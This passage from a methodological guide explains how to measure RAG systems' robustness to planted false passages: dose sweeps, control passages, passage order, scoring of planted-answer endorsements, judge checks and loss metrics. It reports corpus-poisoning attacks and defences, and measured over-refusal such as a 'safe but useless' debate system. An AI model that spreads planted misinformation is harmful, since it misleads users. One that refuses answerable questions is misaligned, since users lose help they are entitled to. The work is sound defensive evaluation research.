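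To see how much this can matter, suppose the true passages all state the correct answer and the false ones all state the same wrong answer. A reader that gives the majority answer would get every question right in the fixed test and 31.7% wrong in the random one. A reader that fails whenever any passage is false would get every question wrong in the fixed test and 92.2% wrong in the random one. A reader that copies the answer from one passage picked at random would get 40% wrong in both tests.

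If P(m) is the probability that a question comes with m false passages, and a(m) is the reader's accuracy on such questions, then its overall accuracy is the sum of P(m) × a(m) over all values of m. Tests with the same average share of false passages are sure to give the same overall accuracy only if each additional false passage lowers accuracy by the same amount.

A real retriever probably produces neither pattern. False passages about the same question tend to resemble each other, so a retriever often finds several for one question and none for others. In a corpus-level test, it is therefore worth reporting how many questions received zero, one, two or more false passages.

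### Building the sweep

A tester can change only the amount of false evidence between conditions by nesting the sets of false passages. For example, a condition with three false passages would include the one used in the previous condition. The difference between the two scores then comes from the two added passages, not from a new selection that happened to be more convincing. The tester should add passages in random order and repeat the sweep with several such orders, because a single order might start with an unusually convincing passage.

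Nesting also lets the tester check the retriever. If the ranking scores stay the same and the tester only adds false passages, the number of false passages in the top ten cannot fall. In Yu and colleagues' data, however, articles with planted errors fell from 24% of BM25's top ten when they were half of the pool to 19% when they were two thirds of it. The ranking must have changed, likely because BM25 weights words by how rare they are in the collection, so adding thousands of articles changes every document's score. Sung and colleagues avoided this by calculating the word statistics on the clean corpus and keeping them fixed. A live system would recalculate them, so a tester who wants to predict its behaviour should do the same and report it.

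The number of passages shown to the reader, k, should stay fixed. Adding false passages to the true ones lengthens the context, which can lower accuracy even when the added passages aren't false. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) model this effect in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. In their model, the reader must pick out one decisive item among N distractors, each with a random relevance score. If p is the probability that a single distractor scores too low to disrupt the reader, the probability that all N do is p^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. They recommend using the same questions while varying the context length, the number of distractors and the position of the evidence separately.

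Replacing true passages with false ones keeps the length constant but also removes correct evidence, so the score reflects both changes. To separate them, the tester can use filler passages, which are on the same topic but do not answer the question. With k = 5, every condition contains one true passage, m false ones and 4 − m filler passages, so the amount of correct evidence stays the same as m increases. This limits the share of false passages to 80%, because a higher share would require removing the true passage.

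The number of passages that support the correct answer may matter more than the share that are false. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, added one false document to the ten that accompany each question in HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. That made 9% of the context false, and the exact match score of Llama3-8B fell from 49.90% to 19.30%. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, swapped names in five of ten Google results, and Phi-3 fell only from 30.25% to 25.93%. The two studies used different models, questions and ways of making false text, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference. But only a few of the ten HotPotQA documents contain facts needed for the answer, and the false document competes with those few. The studies of entity substitution also found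 that swapping names tends to produce weak false passages.

The sweep should include both endpoints. At 0%, the prompt should match the clean prompt character for character. Fasolino built this check into the corrected version of his test. The two answers to identical prompts matched word for word in only 88.4% of the runs, so some changes in answers are noise.

When the share is 100%, the reader sees only false evidence. In RAGStress, Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly without documents, 98.6% with clean ones, and about 27% with factually corrupted ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The clean score is so high because Yang and colleagues wrote the documents from the test questions and their answers. Results at 100% are a poor guide to accuracy on mixed evidence. In *MisleadQA* (2026), models chose the correct answer 17.95% of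 the time when they saw only a false passage, and 77.08% when they also saw a correct one.

To run many conditions, Yang and colleagues put all 182,546 documents into one index, label each as clean or as a particular kind of alteration, and filter at search time to admit only the documents for the current condition. The retriever and index stay the same throughout, so they don't have to build a new index for each level of false evidence.

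### Recording the share that each question received

The reader often gets a different amount of false evidence than the tester requested. Fasolino used simple rules to alter up to three retrieved passages per question, for example by replacing a number or inserting a negation. Each rule works only on passages that contain something it can change. When he requested three altered passages, the number rule altered all three in 6% of cases, the name rule in 29% and the negation rule in 37%. He withdrew an earlier ranking of the rules because the same request produced different amounts of false evidence under each rule.

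The loss of accuracy grows with the number of passages actually altered. Of the answers that were correct with clean passages, 0.4% were no longer correct when no passage had changed, 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The 418 runs with no altered passage are a useful control, because the program had tried to alter a passage and found nothing to edit.

Sorting questions by received dose can bias the comparison. A question could receive three altered passages only if three of its passages contained text the rules could edit, so these questions are not a random sample and may have been easier or harder than the rest before any editing. Sorting by requested dose avoids this problem if the tester assigns the doses at random. It is best to report results both ways.

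A tester can also use the log to estimate the loss under a different mixture. Based on Fasolino's figures, the loss would be 35.7% if every question had exactly one altered passage out of three. If each passage were altered independently with probability one third, the average would still be one in three, but the expected loss would be 30.7%. The five-point gap comes entirely from how the false passages are spread over the questions, assuming that a given number of altered passages causes the same loss for every question.

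### A dose study with one to five passages per question

A November 2026 sweep over the number of false passages per question shows why a tester should log the true evidence along with the false. In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) tested LightRAG, which searches both text passages and a network of facts extracted from them. The corpus held official guidance on UK building regulations, and the 150 questions covered details such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The sweep used nested sets of one, three and five false passages per question, with three runs each. Each half of the questions had its own contaminated copy of the index, and the table gives averages over the two halves.

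| False passages added per question | False references cited per answer | Other references cited per answer | False share of references | Answers with the planted value in place of the correct one | Answers without the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 23% | 13% | 37% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 32% | 16% | 48% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 42% | 24% | 61% |

Every answer already cited the false passage when there was only one, so adding more could not increase how many answers cited false evidence. The extra harm from larger numbers of false passages therefore came from a change in the mix of evidence. The false share of the cited references rose from about 22% to 42%. The false passages did not push out the official guidance, and the system gave more wrong answers even as the number of genuine references doubled from about 3.5 to 7.

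The curve is hard to interpret as the effect of the false share alone, because the total number of references rose from about 4 to 12 at the same time. The share of false passages in the corpus also changed. With 75 questions in each half, five passages per question add 375 false passages to an index of 850 genuine ones. The percentages also refer to the references that the answer cited, which may differ from the passages in the reader's context. In Yu and colleagues' test, articles with planted errors made up 19% of BM25's top ten but only 0.5% of the citations.

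Splitting the questions into halves also provided a control that other testers could copy. The system searched the same contaminated index for the half without false passages, so the score on that half shows whether false passages about some questions reduce accuracy on others. Accuracy on these untargeted questions was 4.0 points lower than in the clean condition, but the effect is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 9.1.

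### Control passages

Extra text can lower accuracy even if it is true, so Pan and colleagues paired the true passage with either three random passages or three false versions of it. The table shows exact-match scores, in per cent, for humans, DeBERTa-V3 and the other four readers they tested. The humans were crowd workers who answered a random sample of 500 questions.

| | With three random passages | With three false passages | Difference in points |
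|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86.57 | 69.13 | −17.44 |
| DeBERTa-V3 | 87.25 | 75.00 | −12.25 |
| Longformer | 82.80 | 67.83 | −14.97 |
| SpanBERT | 81.65 | 64.00 | −17.65 |
| ELECTRA | 78.27 | 64.21 | −14.06 |
| RoBERTa | 77.06 | 61.20 | −15.86 |

Humans lost more accuracy than four of the five models did, which suggests that the task was hard for anyone without outside knowledge or a way to check the sources. Because three of the four passages were altered, following the majority would often have given the wrong answer.

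Random passages mislead a model less than on-topic ones, though. In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Oh and Thorne (2023) gave the FiD reader model the correct passage for 2,539 questions, then added up to four more passages. Adding four random passages changed 2.0% of the answers that had been correct. Adding four that BM25 scored as similar to the question, but that did not contain the answer, changed 15.9%. Some of the loss in Pan and colleagues' table may likewise come from passages that were merely on topic. RAGStress includes a condition with on-topic filler, and Yang and colleagues found that documents with wrong answers were substantially more harmful than the filler.

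Truthful passages in the same style as the false ones control for the effect of writing style. RAGStress has them because one model wrote both its clean and its altered documents. Yu and colleagues' machine-written articles, built from search results, provide a looser control. When these articles filled 81% of BM25's top ten, answer accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 67.7%, so machine-written text did little harm by itself.

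In the truthful control, the extra passages with the correct answer can raise accuracy, so the gap between the truthful and false conditions combines this gain with the loss caused by false passages. Adding the on-topic filler as a third condition lets a tester measure the two effects separately.

### The order of the passages

Models can give different answers when the same passages appear in a different order. In *MisleadQA*, models that saw one correct and one false passage chose the false answer less than 5% of the time when the correct passage came first, and more than 37% of the time when the false passage came first. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical questions. All six models were more accurate with the correct document first, although for one of them the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Reversing the two documents changed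 between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model.

Other models show the opposite preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) compares reliable and unreliable sources that disagree. Llama 3.3 70B was 9 to 24 points more accurate when an Encyclopaedia Britannica text came before a Reddit post than when it came after, while GPT-4o was 7 to 22 points less accurate. The order made no clear difference to o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found smaller order effects in reasoning models, with o3-mini the most stable.

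Part of the disagreement may come from where the question appears in the prompt. *MisleadQA* puts the question before the passages, so the first passage is closest to the question. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), models relied more on whichever statement came immediately before the question. Both results would fit a preference for the text nearest the question. One can test this with four arrangements, placing the false passage first or last and the question before or after the passages.

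Order also complicates comparisons between corpus-level and context-level tests. Retrievers usually return passages in rank order, and false passages that closely match the question tend to rank high. A corpus-level test should keep that order, since it is part of the system. In a context-level test, the tester should shuffle the passages for each question, record their positions, and use the same arrangement for every reader. With only two passages, the tester can easily run both orders. FiD is an exception among readers because it processes each passage separately and has no information about their order.

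### A realistic range

Many published experiments vary the share of false evidence up to high levels, and *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) plots accuracy against that share as a "poison ratio curve". The part of such a curve that applies to a real system depends on how much of what its retriever returns is false.

Liu and colleagues provide the best available figure for how often web search results conflict. They took 1,510 questions labelled unambiguous in an earlier dataset, collected up to ten Google results for each, and asked crowd workers whether the results gave more than one possible answer. The workers found more than one for about 25% of the questions. The rate ranged from 19% to 29% across the three parts of the dataset, and was almost 40% for questions beginning with "how".

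The 25% is the share of questions with conflicting results, not the share of evidence that is false. Most of the results for a conflicting question may still be right. If one in ten results were wrong for each of these questions, and none were wrong for the others, an average of 2.5% of the context would be false. If five in ten were wrong, the average would be 12.5%. Results can also conflict without any being false, since one source may be outdated or may give a different answer that the question allows. The labels are uncertain too. One worker judged each question, and when one of the researchers rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether there was a conflict was only moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615).

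A model judged only 51.69% of Yu and colleagues' Google results correct against the reference answer. The other 48% is better understood as an upper limit on false evidence than as an estimate of it, because a page may fail this test just by not containing the answer.

A plausible test for ordinary web search would leave about three quarters of the questions without any conflicting passage and give each of the rest one to five false passages out of ten. Giving every question the same small share would reproduce the average but not the uneven spread of false passages across questions. Deliberate manipulation needs a separate range, because a few passages written for one question can take up half of the retrieved results while remaining a tiny part of the corpus. For manipulation, varying the number of false passages per question is therefore more informative than varying their share of the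 corpus.

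## Deciding whether an answer was corrupted

After a sweep, the tester has a reply to every question in every condition and needs to decide which replies the false passages corrupted. Marking each reply only as right or wrong hides differences between the errors. A refusal, an unrelated mistake and a repeat of the planted answer all lower accuracy by the same amount, but only the repeat clearly comes from the false passage.

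### Five outcomes for one question

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, asked four systems which baseball shortstop has won the most Gold Gloves, an award for fielding. The correct answer is Ozzie Smith, but a false passage gave the answer as Omar Vizquel. The table applies four scoring rules to five made-up replies, one for each outcome that a tester should distinguish.

| Reply | Outcome | Exact match with the correct answer | Contains the correct answer | Contains the planted answer | Endorses the planted answer |
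|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ozzie Smith" | Correct | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Omar Vizquel, though older sources list Ozzie Smith" | Planted wrong answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Derek Jeter" | Other wrong answer | No | No | No | No |
| "I don't know" | Abstention | No | No | No | No |
| "Sources disagree: most name Ozzie Smith, one names Omar Vizquel" | Reports the conflict | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the judge |

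Exact match gives the last four replies the same score. A search for the correct name marks the second reply correct, although it is wrong, and a search for the planted name doesn't distinguish the second reply from the fifth. No rule in the table distinguishes "Derek Jeter" from a refusal.

Korn's systems gave similar replies. A standard system, which retrieves once before answering, named Vizquel and noted that many sources list Smith. An agent that could search repeatedly named Smith and added that one document incorrectly put Vizquel first. Both replies contain both names, so string matching gives these opposite answers the same score.

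Some replies need finer categories. Korn uses seven, which separate a correct answer that flags the conflict from a reply that offers both answers without choosing. Most benchmarks treat abstention as yes-or-no, but a reply can also decline and then answer anyway, which *MARO* (2026) calls partial abstention. A tester who counts "I can't confirm this, but it was Omar Vizquel" as a refusal misses a planted answer. It is safer to score the answer the reply leaves the user with and record the hedge separately.

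### Why the two rates need not add up to one

Many studies report accuracy as the share of replies that contain the correct answer and the target-answer rate as the share that contain the planted one. Some replies contain both and some contain neither, so

accuracy + target-answer rate = 1 + share with both − share with neither

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, gave reader models five passages, one of them false. On HotpotQA, an undefended Llama model had an accuracy of 15% and a target-answer rate of 68%. These add up to 83%, so at least 17% of the replies contained neither answer. On TriviaQA, the same model's rates were 54% and 47%, which add up to 101%.

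On TriviaQA, 80% of the replies from Qwen3, a model that reasons before it answers, contained the correct answer, and 81% contained the false one. At least 61% must have contained both, probably because reasoning that compares two candidates names them both. An "attack success rate" of 81% therefore does not by itself mean that accuracy collapsed.

A lower target-answer rate doesn't guarantee more correct answers either. Dekel and colleagues' defence stops the reader's attention mechanism from linking one retrieved passage to another. In one HotpotQA test, it cut the target-answer rate from 78% to 54%, but accuracy rose only from 7% to 13%. They suggest that some replies changed from the planted target answer to a different wrong answer.

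### Systems that refuse often

Refusals lower the target-answer rate without making a system more useful. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), for example, counts refusals and unreadable outputs as failed attacks, so a system that refused every question would get the best possible score, zero.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, made refusals easy to count by requiring every reply to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain". He tested three small models with one false passage among four that did not contain the answer. When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 63% gave the planted name and 3% were correct.

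As shares of all questions, these are roughly 26% planted answers, 14% other wrong answers, 1% correct answers and 58% abstentions. Reporting the 26% target-answer rate alone would leave out the other errors, and the 1% accuracy alone would not show that most responses were abstentions.

Setiawan also measured needless abstention. He took the questions a model answered correctly with good passages under the ordinary abstention prompt, then counted how often the model declined to answer them under each of the other prompts and checks. One check compared the reader's answer with its closed-book answer and abstained if the two conflicted. This cut the rate of answering on false evidence from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers when the passages were good.

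Whether a refusal is right depends on the evidence. Setiawan counted every answer given on false evidence as a failure, even a correct one, because no passage supported it. This scoring suits a system that must answer only from its documents. But if the reader also received a true passage, a refusal fails to use it. Testers who log the retrieved passages can report refusals separately for questions with and without a true passage.

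Hedged replies also complicate the comparison. Korn ran the four systems, all using GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions, each with one false passage that described other sources as outdated. The debate system gives each passage to a separate copy of the model and combines the copies' answers, and the recursive system writes code to search about 2,600 passages. The figures are percentages of replies, with tentative answers counted as correct or wrong.

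| System | Correct | Both answers, no choice | No answer | Wrong | Reported target-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.5 | 10.9 | 0.1 | 72.6 | 83.0 |
| Agent | 51.5 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 29.3 | 45.9 |
| Recursive | 69.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 27.0 |
| Debate | 26.8 | 52.2 | 19.4 | 1.5 | 51.9 |

The debate system almost never gave a wrong answer, but it reached no answer on 41.4% of the questions even without false passages. Counting only wrong answers would make it look the safest. Korn calls the system's trade-off "safe but useless" and cautions that his version of the system differs from the original.

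The same system had the second-worst reported target-answer rate. Korn counts a reply as a successful attack if it contains the planted answer and does not produce the correct one, and replies that list both without choosing generally met that rule. Counting these hedged replies as successful attacks also creates most of the 19-point gap in target-answer rate between the agent and the recursive system, which gave wrong answers equally often.

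### What string matching gets wrong

String matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early study of planted passages, looked for the planted answer anywhere in the reply and found that the results differed only slightly from human evaluation. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also reports that string matching agrees closely with human judgments on questions with short, definite answers.

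The simplest failure in matching answers against a list is a missed alias, such as "NYC" for "New York City". Missing an alias of the correct answer makes the damage look larger, while missing an alias of the planted answer makes it look smaller. *InceptionRAG* (2026) therefore adds paraphrases of the planted answer to the list. A tester needs to expand both lists with equal care, since expanding only one biases the comparison between the two rates.

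Short strings cause the opposite error. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that a search for the planted answer "no" finds it inside "I do not know". Matching whole words would fix that case but not one in *PURPOSE* (2026), where the correct answer, "midpiece", is part of the longer planted answer. Every reply that gives the planted answer also contains the correct one, so a rule that first looks for the correct answer marks the attack as a failure.

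Even with better lists, string matching can count an answer as endorsed when the reply only mentions it. One reply in *PoisonedRAG* included the planted answer, John Williams, but only as the answer that would be right in an alternate universe. String matching counted this as a successful attack, but the human evaluators did not.

### Sixty mentions, eleven endorsements

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, October 2026) shows how far this confusion can distort a comparison. Dahal and Xiong compared answers with and without a defence, on clean and on contaminated evidence, using 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and Llama 3 8B as the reader. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply endorsed the planted answer, and was allowed to answer "uncertain".

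They tested three defences. KeywordAgg answers from each passage separately and combines the results, a cautious prompt warns the reader about unreliable evidence, and TrustRAG filters suspicious passages and has the reader resolve conflicts. The tested versions of KeywordAgg and TrustRAG were adapted from published methods, so the results do not measure how well the originals work. The table gives counts out of 100 for tests with one false passage per question. Uncertain labels are in brackets.

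| Defence | HotpotQA: contains planted answer | HotpotQA: endorses it | Natural Questions: contains planted answer | Natural Questions: endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 (9) | 64 | 42 (11) |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 (13) | 42 | 20 (13) |
| Cautious prompt | 72 | 61 (10) | 70 | 55 (13) |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) | 46 | 7 (11) |

On HotpotQA, the judge found 11 endorsements of the planted answer with TrustRAG and 35 without it. String matching shows no benefit from the defence, because it counts 60 planted strings in both cases. The difference in endorsements would remain even if all ten uncertain replies with TrustRAG were endorsements and none of the nine without it were, since the counts would then be 21 and 35.

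The choice of scorer also reverses a ranking. On Natural Questions, KeywordAgg scores 42 and TrustRAG 46 under string matching, but KeywordAgg scores 20 and TrustRAG 7 under judged endorsement (lower is better). Under the same extreme assumption about uncertain labels, the judged scores would be 20 and 18, so that ranking depends somewhat more on how the judge resolved doubtful replies.

The totals on HotpotQA were equal at 60 because TrustRAG removed the planted string from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of replies and confirmed 16 of the 20 apparent preventions, but only 6 of the 20 apparent new failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the defended reply mentioned the planted answer while questioning or rejecting the false evidence.

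The manual review found a net gain of 10 answers, compared with the judge's 24. The review covered only questions whose labels changed, so it left out 40 questions where the planted string appeared in both replies. If the undefended system endorsed the planted answer on one of these and the defended system mentioned it only to reject it, the judge would count an improvement that string matching misses. Errors by the judge could also explain some of the gap.

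Part of the problem is the length of the replies. TrustRAG's answers to a separate set of clean questions had a median length of 170.5 words, which is long enough to mention a claim and argue against it. Replies this long also almost always fail exact match, even when they are right.

### When the choice of scorer matters

Dekel and colleagues reached the opposite result in February 2026. They rescored their main experiments with a language model, Phi-3-medium, and found the same overall pattern as with string matching. Their defence still beat the standard system, usually by a larger margin. But on Natural Questions with one false passage among five, rescoring raised the undefended target-answer rate from 41% to 53% and the defended rate from 17% to 28%.

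The set-up makes this agreement less surprising. Dekel and colleagues told the readers to keep their answers "short and concise", which left little room to discuss a rejected claim. The judge counted a reply as a success for the attack if it included the planted answer, much as string matching does, and had no label for replies that did not attempt an answer. Because both scorers check whether the planted answer is included, their agreement is weak evidence of how either would compare with a judge that checks whether the reply endorses that answer.

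On Natural Questions, the scoring method reversed one close comparison. The target-answer rate of Discern&Answer, a rival defence, was 3 points below the undefended system's under string matching but 1 point above it under the judge.

String matching is therefore probably good enough when replies are a few words long, answers are distinctive names and systems differ by a wide margin. The choice of scorer matters more when systems explain their answers, when a defence encourages them to discuss conflicting evidence, or when one system writes much longer replies than another. It also matters for yes-or-no questions and for planted answers that overlap with the correct one. A quick check is to read the replies that contain both the correct and the planted answer. If there are only a few, using a judge that decides which answer each reply endorses probably won't change the ranking.

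### Checking the judge

A language-model judge also makes mistakes, and a single agreement figure can hide them. In Dahal and Xiong's check, people labelled 100 replies without knowing which system had produced them. Five had no planted answer, and of the other 95, the judge was uncertain about 26 and agreed with the human label on 64. Agreement was therefore 93% if the uncertain replies are excluded and 67% if they count as disagreements. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary replies may well be higher.

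The judge was less reliable on whether an answer was correct than on whether the system had abstained. It agreed with people on 50 of the 68 replies that it labelled yes or no for correctness, compared with 67 of 71 for abstention. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge was uncertain whether 147 of TrustRAG's replies were correct, so the study can't establish whether the defence kept the system useful.

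Hedged replies are a common source of judging errors. The judge in *Cordon-MAS* (2026) agreed with a human majority on 98 of 100 replies, and both disagreements were hedged mentions that it had labelled as endorsements. But it had labelled only 25 replies as endorsements, so 8% of those labels were wrong.

Finer categories make the task harder. Korn's judge matched human labels on 86.5% of 384 replies, but its label for a correct answer that flags the conflict was right only 48.5% of the time. The judge gave that label to about 33 replies, while human labelers gave it to 16. A system could therefore seem good at detecting false evidence mainly because the judge applies that label too often. The judge and the reader were also both GPT-5-mini, so they may share errors.

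*ToxicRAG* (2026) reports its judge's errors more usefully, in a table of judge labels against human labels for each question set. On HotpotQA, the judge counted 78 successful attacks out of 100 and the human majority counted 75, because the judge wrongly added five and missed two. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, both counted 54, but the judge had wrongly added two and missed two. These errors cancel in the total but still matter when a tester compares the same question across conditions.

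A reliable check therefore samples replies from every system and condition, hides their source from the people labelling them, and reports the errors for each outcome separately. Uncertain labels should be reported as a range, as in the calculation for TrustRAG. Saving every reply in full also helps. Dahal and Xiong's software at first kept only the first line of KeywordAgg's final response, so it counted 23 planted strings on HotpotQA instead of 60. They could correct this without rerunning the system because the complete replies were still in the logs.

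### Correct answers on false evidence

A correct answer may also need checking, because it doesn't prove that the reader resisted the false passages. In *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) examined 20 TriviaQA questions that the FiD reader still answered correctly at the highest level of contamination, where all the evidence was supposed to be false. In 65% of cases, none of the passages contained the correct answer, and they concluded that the model had used its parametric knowledge. These were mostly easy questions, such as which country Dubrovnik is in.

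The other 35% came from missed aliases. In one example, the question was which dance craze took its name from a city in South Carolina. The answer list included "The Charleston" and "Charleston dance" but not plain "Charleston", so the program that falsified the passages left that word in place. The evidence was therefore not entirely false, and the reader copied the correct answer from it. The scorer rightly accepted the answer, probably because normalisation removes "the" from "The Charleston".

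The 65% comes from only 20 cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. A tester can make the same distinction on every question by searching the retrieved passages for the correct answer, with the same normalisation the scorer uses, and checking whether the reader also gave that answer in the closed-book condition.

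## Turning scores into a measure of lost accuracy

After scoring, a tester knows how many questions the system answered correctly in the closed-book, clean and contaminated conditions. There are several ways to turn these counts into one figure for lost accuracy, and different methods can rank two systems in opposite orders.

### Two systems and 1,000 questions

Suppose a tester gives two systems the same 1,000 questions and the same false passages, with these made-up results:

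| Number of questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct closed-book | 500 | 300 |
| Correct when clean | 800 | 500 |
| Lost (correct when clean, wrong when contaminated) | 240 | 160 |
| Gained (wrong when clean, correct when contaminated) | 40 | 10 |
| Correct when contaminated | 600 | 350 |

The next table gives six measures calculated from these counts. In the formulas, "clean", "contaminated" and "closed-book" stand for accuracy in each condition.

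| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining accuracy | contaminated | 60% | 35% |
| Absolute drop | clean − contaminated | 20 points | 15 points |
| Relative drop | (clean − contaminated) / clean | 25% | 30% |
| Loss rate | lost / correct when clean | 30% | 32% |
| Gain over closed-book | contaminated − closed-book | +10 points | +5 points |
| Retained share of retrieval's benefit | (contaminated − closed-book) / (clean − closed-book) | 33% | 25% |

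System A looks better on every measure except the absolute drop, where System B looks more robust. This isn't enough to conclude that A is better overall, because the six measures are calculated from the same few counts and assess different things.

Remaining accuracy is how often the system is right when false evidence is present. It matters most to someone choosing a system for a contaminated corpus, but it is a poor measure of robustness. If A had fallen from 80% to 40%, it would have lost half of its correct answers but would still beat B's 35%.

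The absolute drop is the number of extra wrong answers per 100 questions. It is useful for estimating the harm from contamination, but it favours weak systems, because a system's drop can't exceed its clean score.

The relative drop corrects for this by giving the loss as a share of the starting accuracy, but it becomes erratic when that accuracy is low. A fall from 4% to 2% is a relative drop of 50%, though it affects only two questions in 100. Guessing also distorts the relative drop. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a system that falls from 80% to pure guessing still scores 25%, so its relative drop is 69% rather than 100%.

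Both drops are net figures, since they subtract the gained answers from the lost ones. An answer can become correct after contamination because the model's output varies, or because the false passage displaced another passage that had confused the reader. The loss rate leaves these gains out:

relative drop = loss rate − gained / correct when clean

For System A this is 30% − 5% = 25%, and for System B it is 32% − 2% = 30%. The systems differ by five points on this measure and by two on the loss rate. The loss rate is better for studying how false passages change correct answers, but it exaggerates the harm to overall accuracy and includes answers that changed by chance.

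### What remains of the benefit of retrieval

The two measures that use the closed-book score help an operator decide whether the system should retrieve passages at all. System A still gains 10 points from its contaminated corpus, so its users would be worse off without retrieval. Its retained share is 33%, so the false passages cancelled two thirds of the 30 points that clean retrieval had added.

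A negative retained share means retrieval has become harmful. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Yang and colleagues tested in RAGStress, the accuracies with factually corrupted documents give a retained share of about −27%.

The retained share is unreliable when clean retrieval adds little. If a system scores 50% closed-book, 52% with clean evidence and 49% with contaminated evidence, its retained share is −50%, although contamination put it only one point below its closed-book score. The measure makes no sense when clean retrieval lowers accuracy, as it did in Fasolino's test. The counts of correct answers there give a retained share of (102 − 123) / (114 − 123), or 233%, as if contamination had more than doubled the benefit. Testers should use this measure only when the clean score is well above the closed-book score, and otherwise report the three accuracies.

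The closed-book prompt also differs from the prompt with passages, so the gain over closed-book includes any effect of the change in wording.

### Why each system's own correct answers are a different test

Two systems can have similar loss rates overall but differ widely on the questions they share. System A has a loss rate of 30% on 800 questions and System B has one of 32% on 500, but A's set probably includes harder questions. Suppose that 450 questions are in both sets. On those, A loses 90 answers (20%) and B loses 144 (32%).

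| Questions answered correctly when clean | A loses | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| By both systems (450) | 90 (20%) | 144 (32%) |
| By A only (350) | 150 (43%) | – |
| By B only (50) | – | 16 (32%) |
| All of the system's own | 240 (30%) | 160 (32%) |

On the shared questions, System A is clearly more robust. Its overall loss rate is higher because it also correctly answered 350 questions that B got wrong even with clean evidence, and it lost 43% of those. In effect, A gets a worse loss rate for having answered more questions correctly with clean evidence.

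The same problem arises when the reference is the closed-book condition. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked for it in *RAG-Stress* (a different benchmark from Yang and colleagues' RAGStress), using 500 questions from TriviaQA. Llama-3-8B answered 338 of them correctly closed-book and Qwen3-8B answered 259, including 232 that both answered correctly. The researchers then gave the models passages that supported a planted wrong answer, under two prompts. In one, they instructed the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, and in the other, to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

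The document-first prompt raised adoption of the planted answer by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen when each model was measured on the questions it had answered correctly. On the 232 shared questions, the increases were 17.7 and 9.9 points. Using the shared questions hardly changed the result for Qwen, but it widened the gap between the models from 4.3 points to 7.8.

Differences in what the models know can be much larger than this. In a test on 1,000 English medical exam questions, Zhou and colleagues found that, under the document-first prompt, GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer on 21.4% of the 912 questions it had answered correctly closed-book. Mistral-7B did so on 44.2% of its 541. Judged by these rates, Mistral is about twice as easy to mislead. But GPT-5.6 replaced about 195 correct answers with planted ones and Mistral about 239, only 22% more. The rate better measures how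 each model treats a false passage when it knows the answer, while the number of replaced answers measures how much harm the passages did across the whole test.

Comparing systems only on shared questions favours easy questions, because every system had to answer them correctly, and the shared set shrinks whenever the tester adds another system. Adding a weak system can even change the ranking of two systems already in the comparison. It is therefore best to report the loss on the shared questions alongside the loss on each system's own set, with the size of each set.

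### Why one clean run exaggerates the loss

A loss rate can be well above zero even if the false passages have no effect. The system answers some borderline questions correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A tester who keeps only the questions answered correctly on a single clean run also keeps those the system got right by luck. The system will get some of these wrong on any second run, and the tester will count them as losses.

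Suppose a system always answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, always fails on 100, and has an even chance on each of the other 200. On the clean run it gets about 800 right, including about 100 of the even-chance questions. On a second run with exactly the same passages, it will get about 50 of those 100 wrong. The loss rate is 50 / 800, or 6.25%, without any false evidence. The absolute drop is zero on average, because about 50 of the even-chance questions that it failed on the first run succeed on the second.

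In general, if p is the chance of a correct answer to a particular question on any one run, the expected loss rate from chance alone is

sum of p × (1 − p) over all questions / sum of p over all questions

Only borderline questions add to the numerator, since p × (1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1. Systems with more borderline questions get a larger false loss, so the error can also distort comparisons between systems.

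A second clean run fixes most of this. The tester selects questions using the first run, then measures the second clean run and the contaminated run on those questions. If the system misses 30% of them in the contaminated run and 6% in the second clean run, the false passages account for about 24 percentage points of the loss. Keeping only questions that the system answered correctly in three clean runs also helps. In the example, this would leave about 725 questions and cut the false loss to 1.7%, but it would also remove most of the borderline questions, on which false evidence may matter most.

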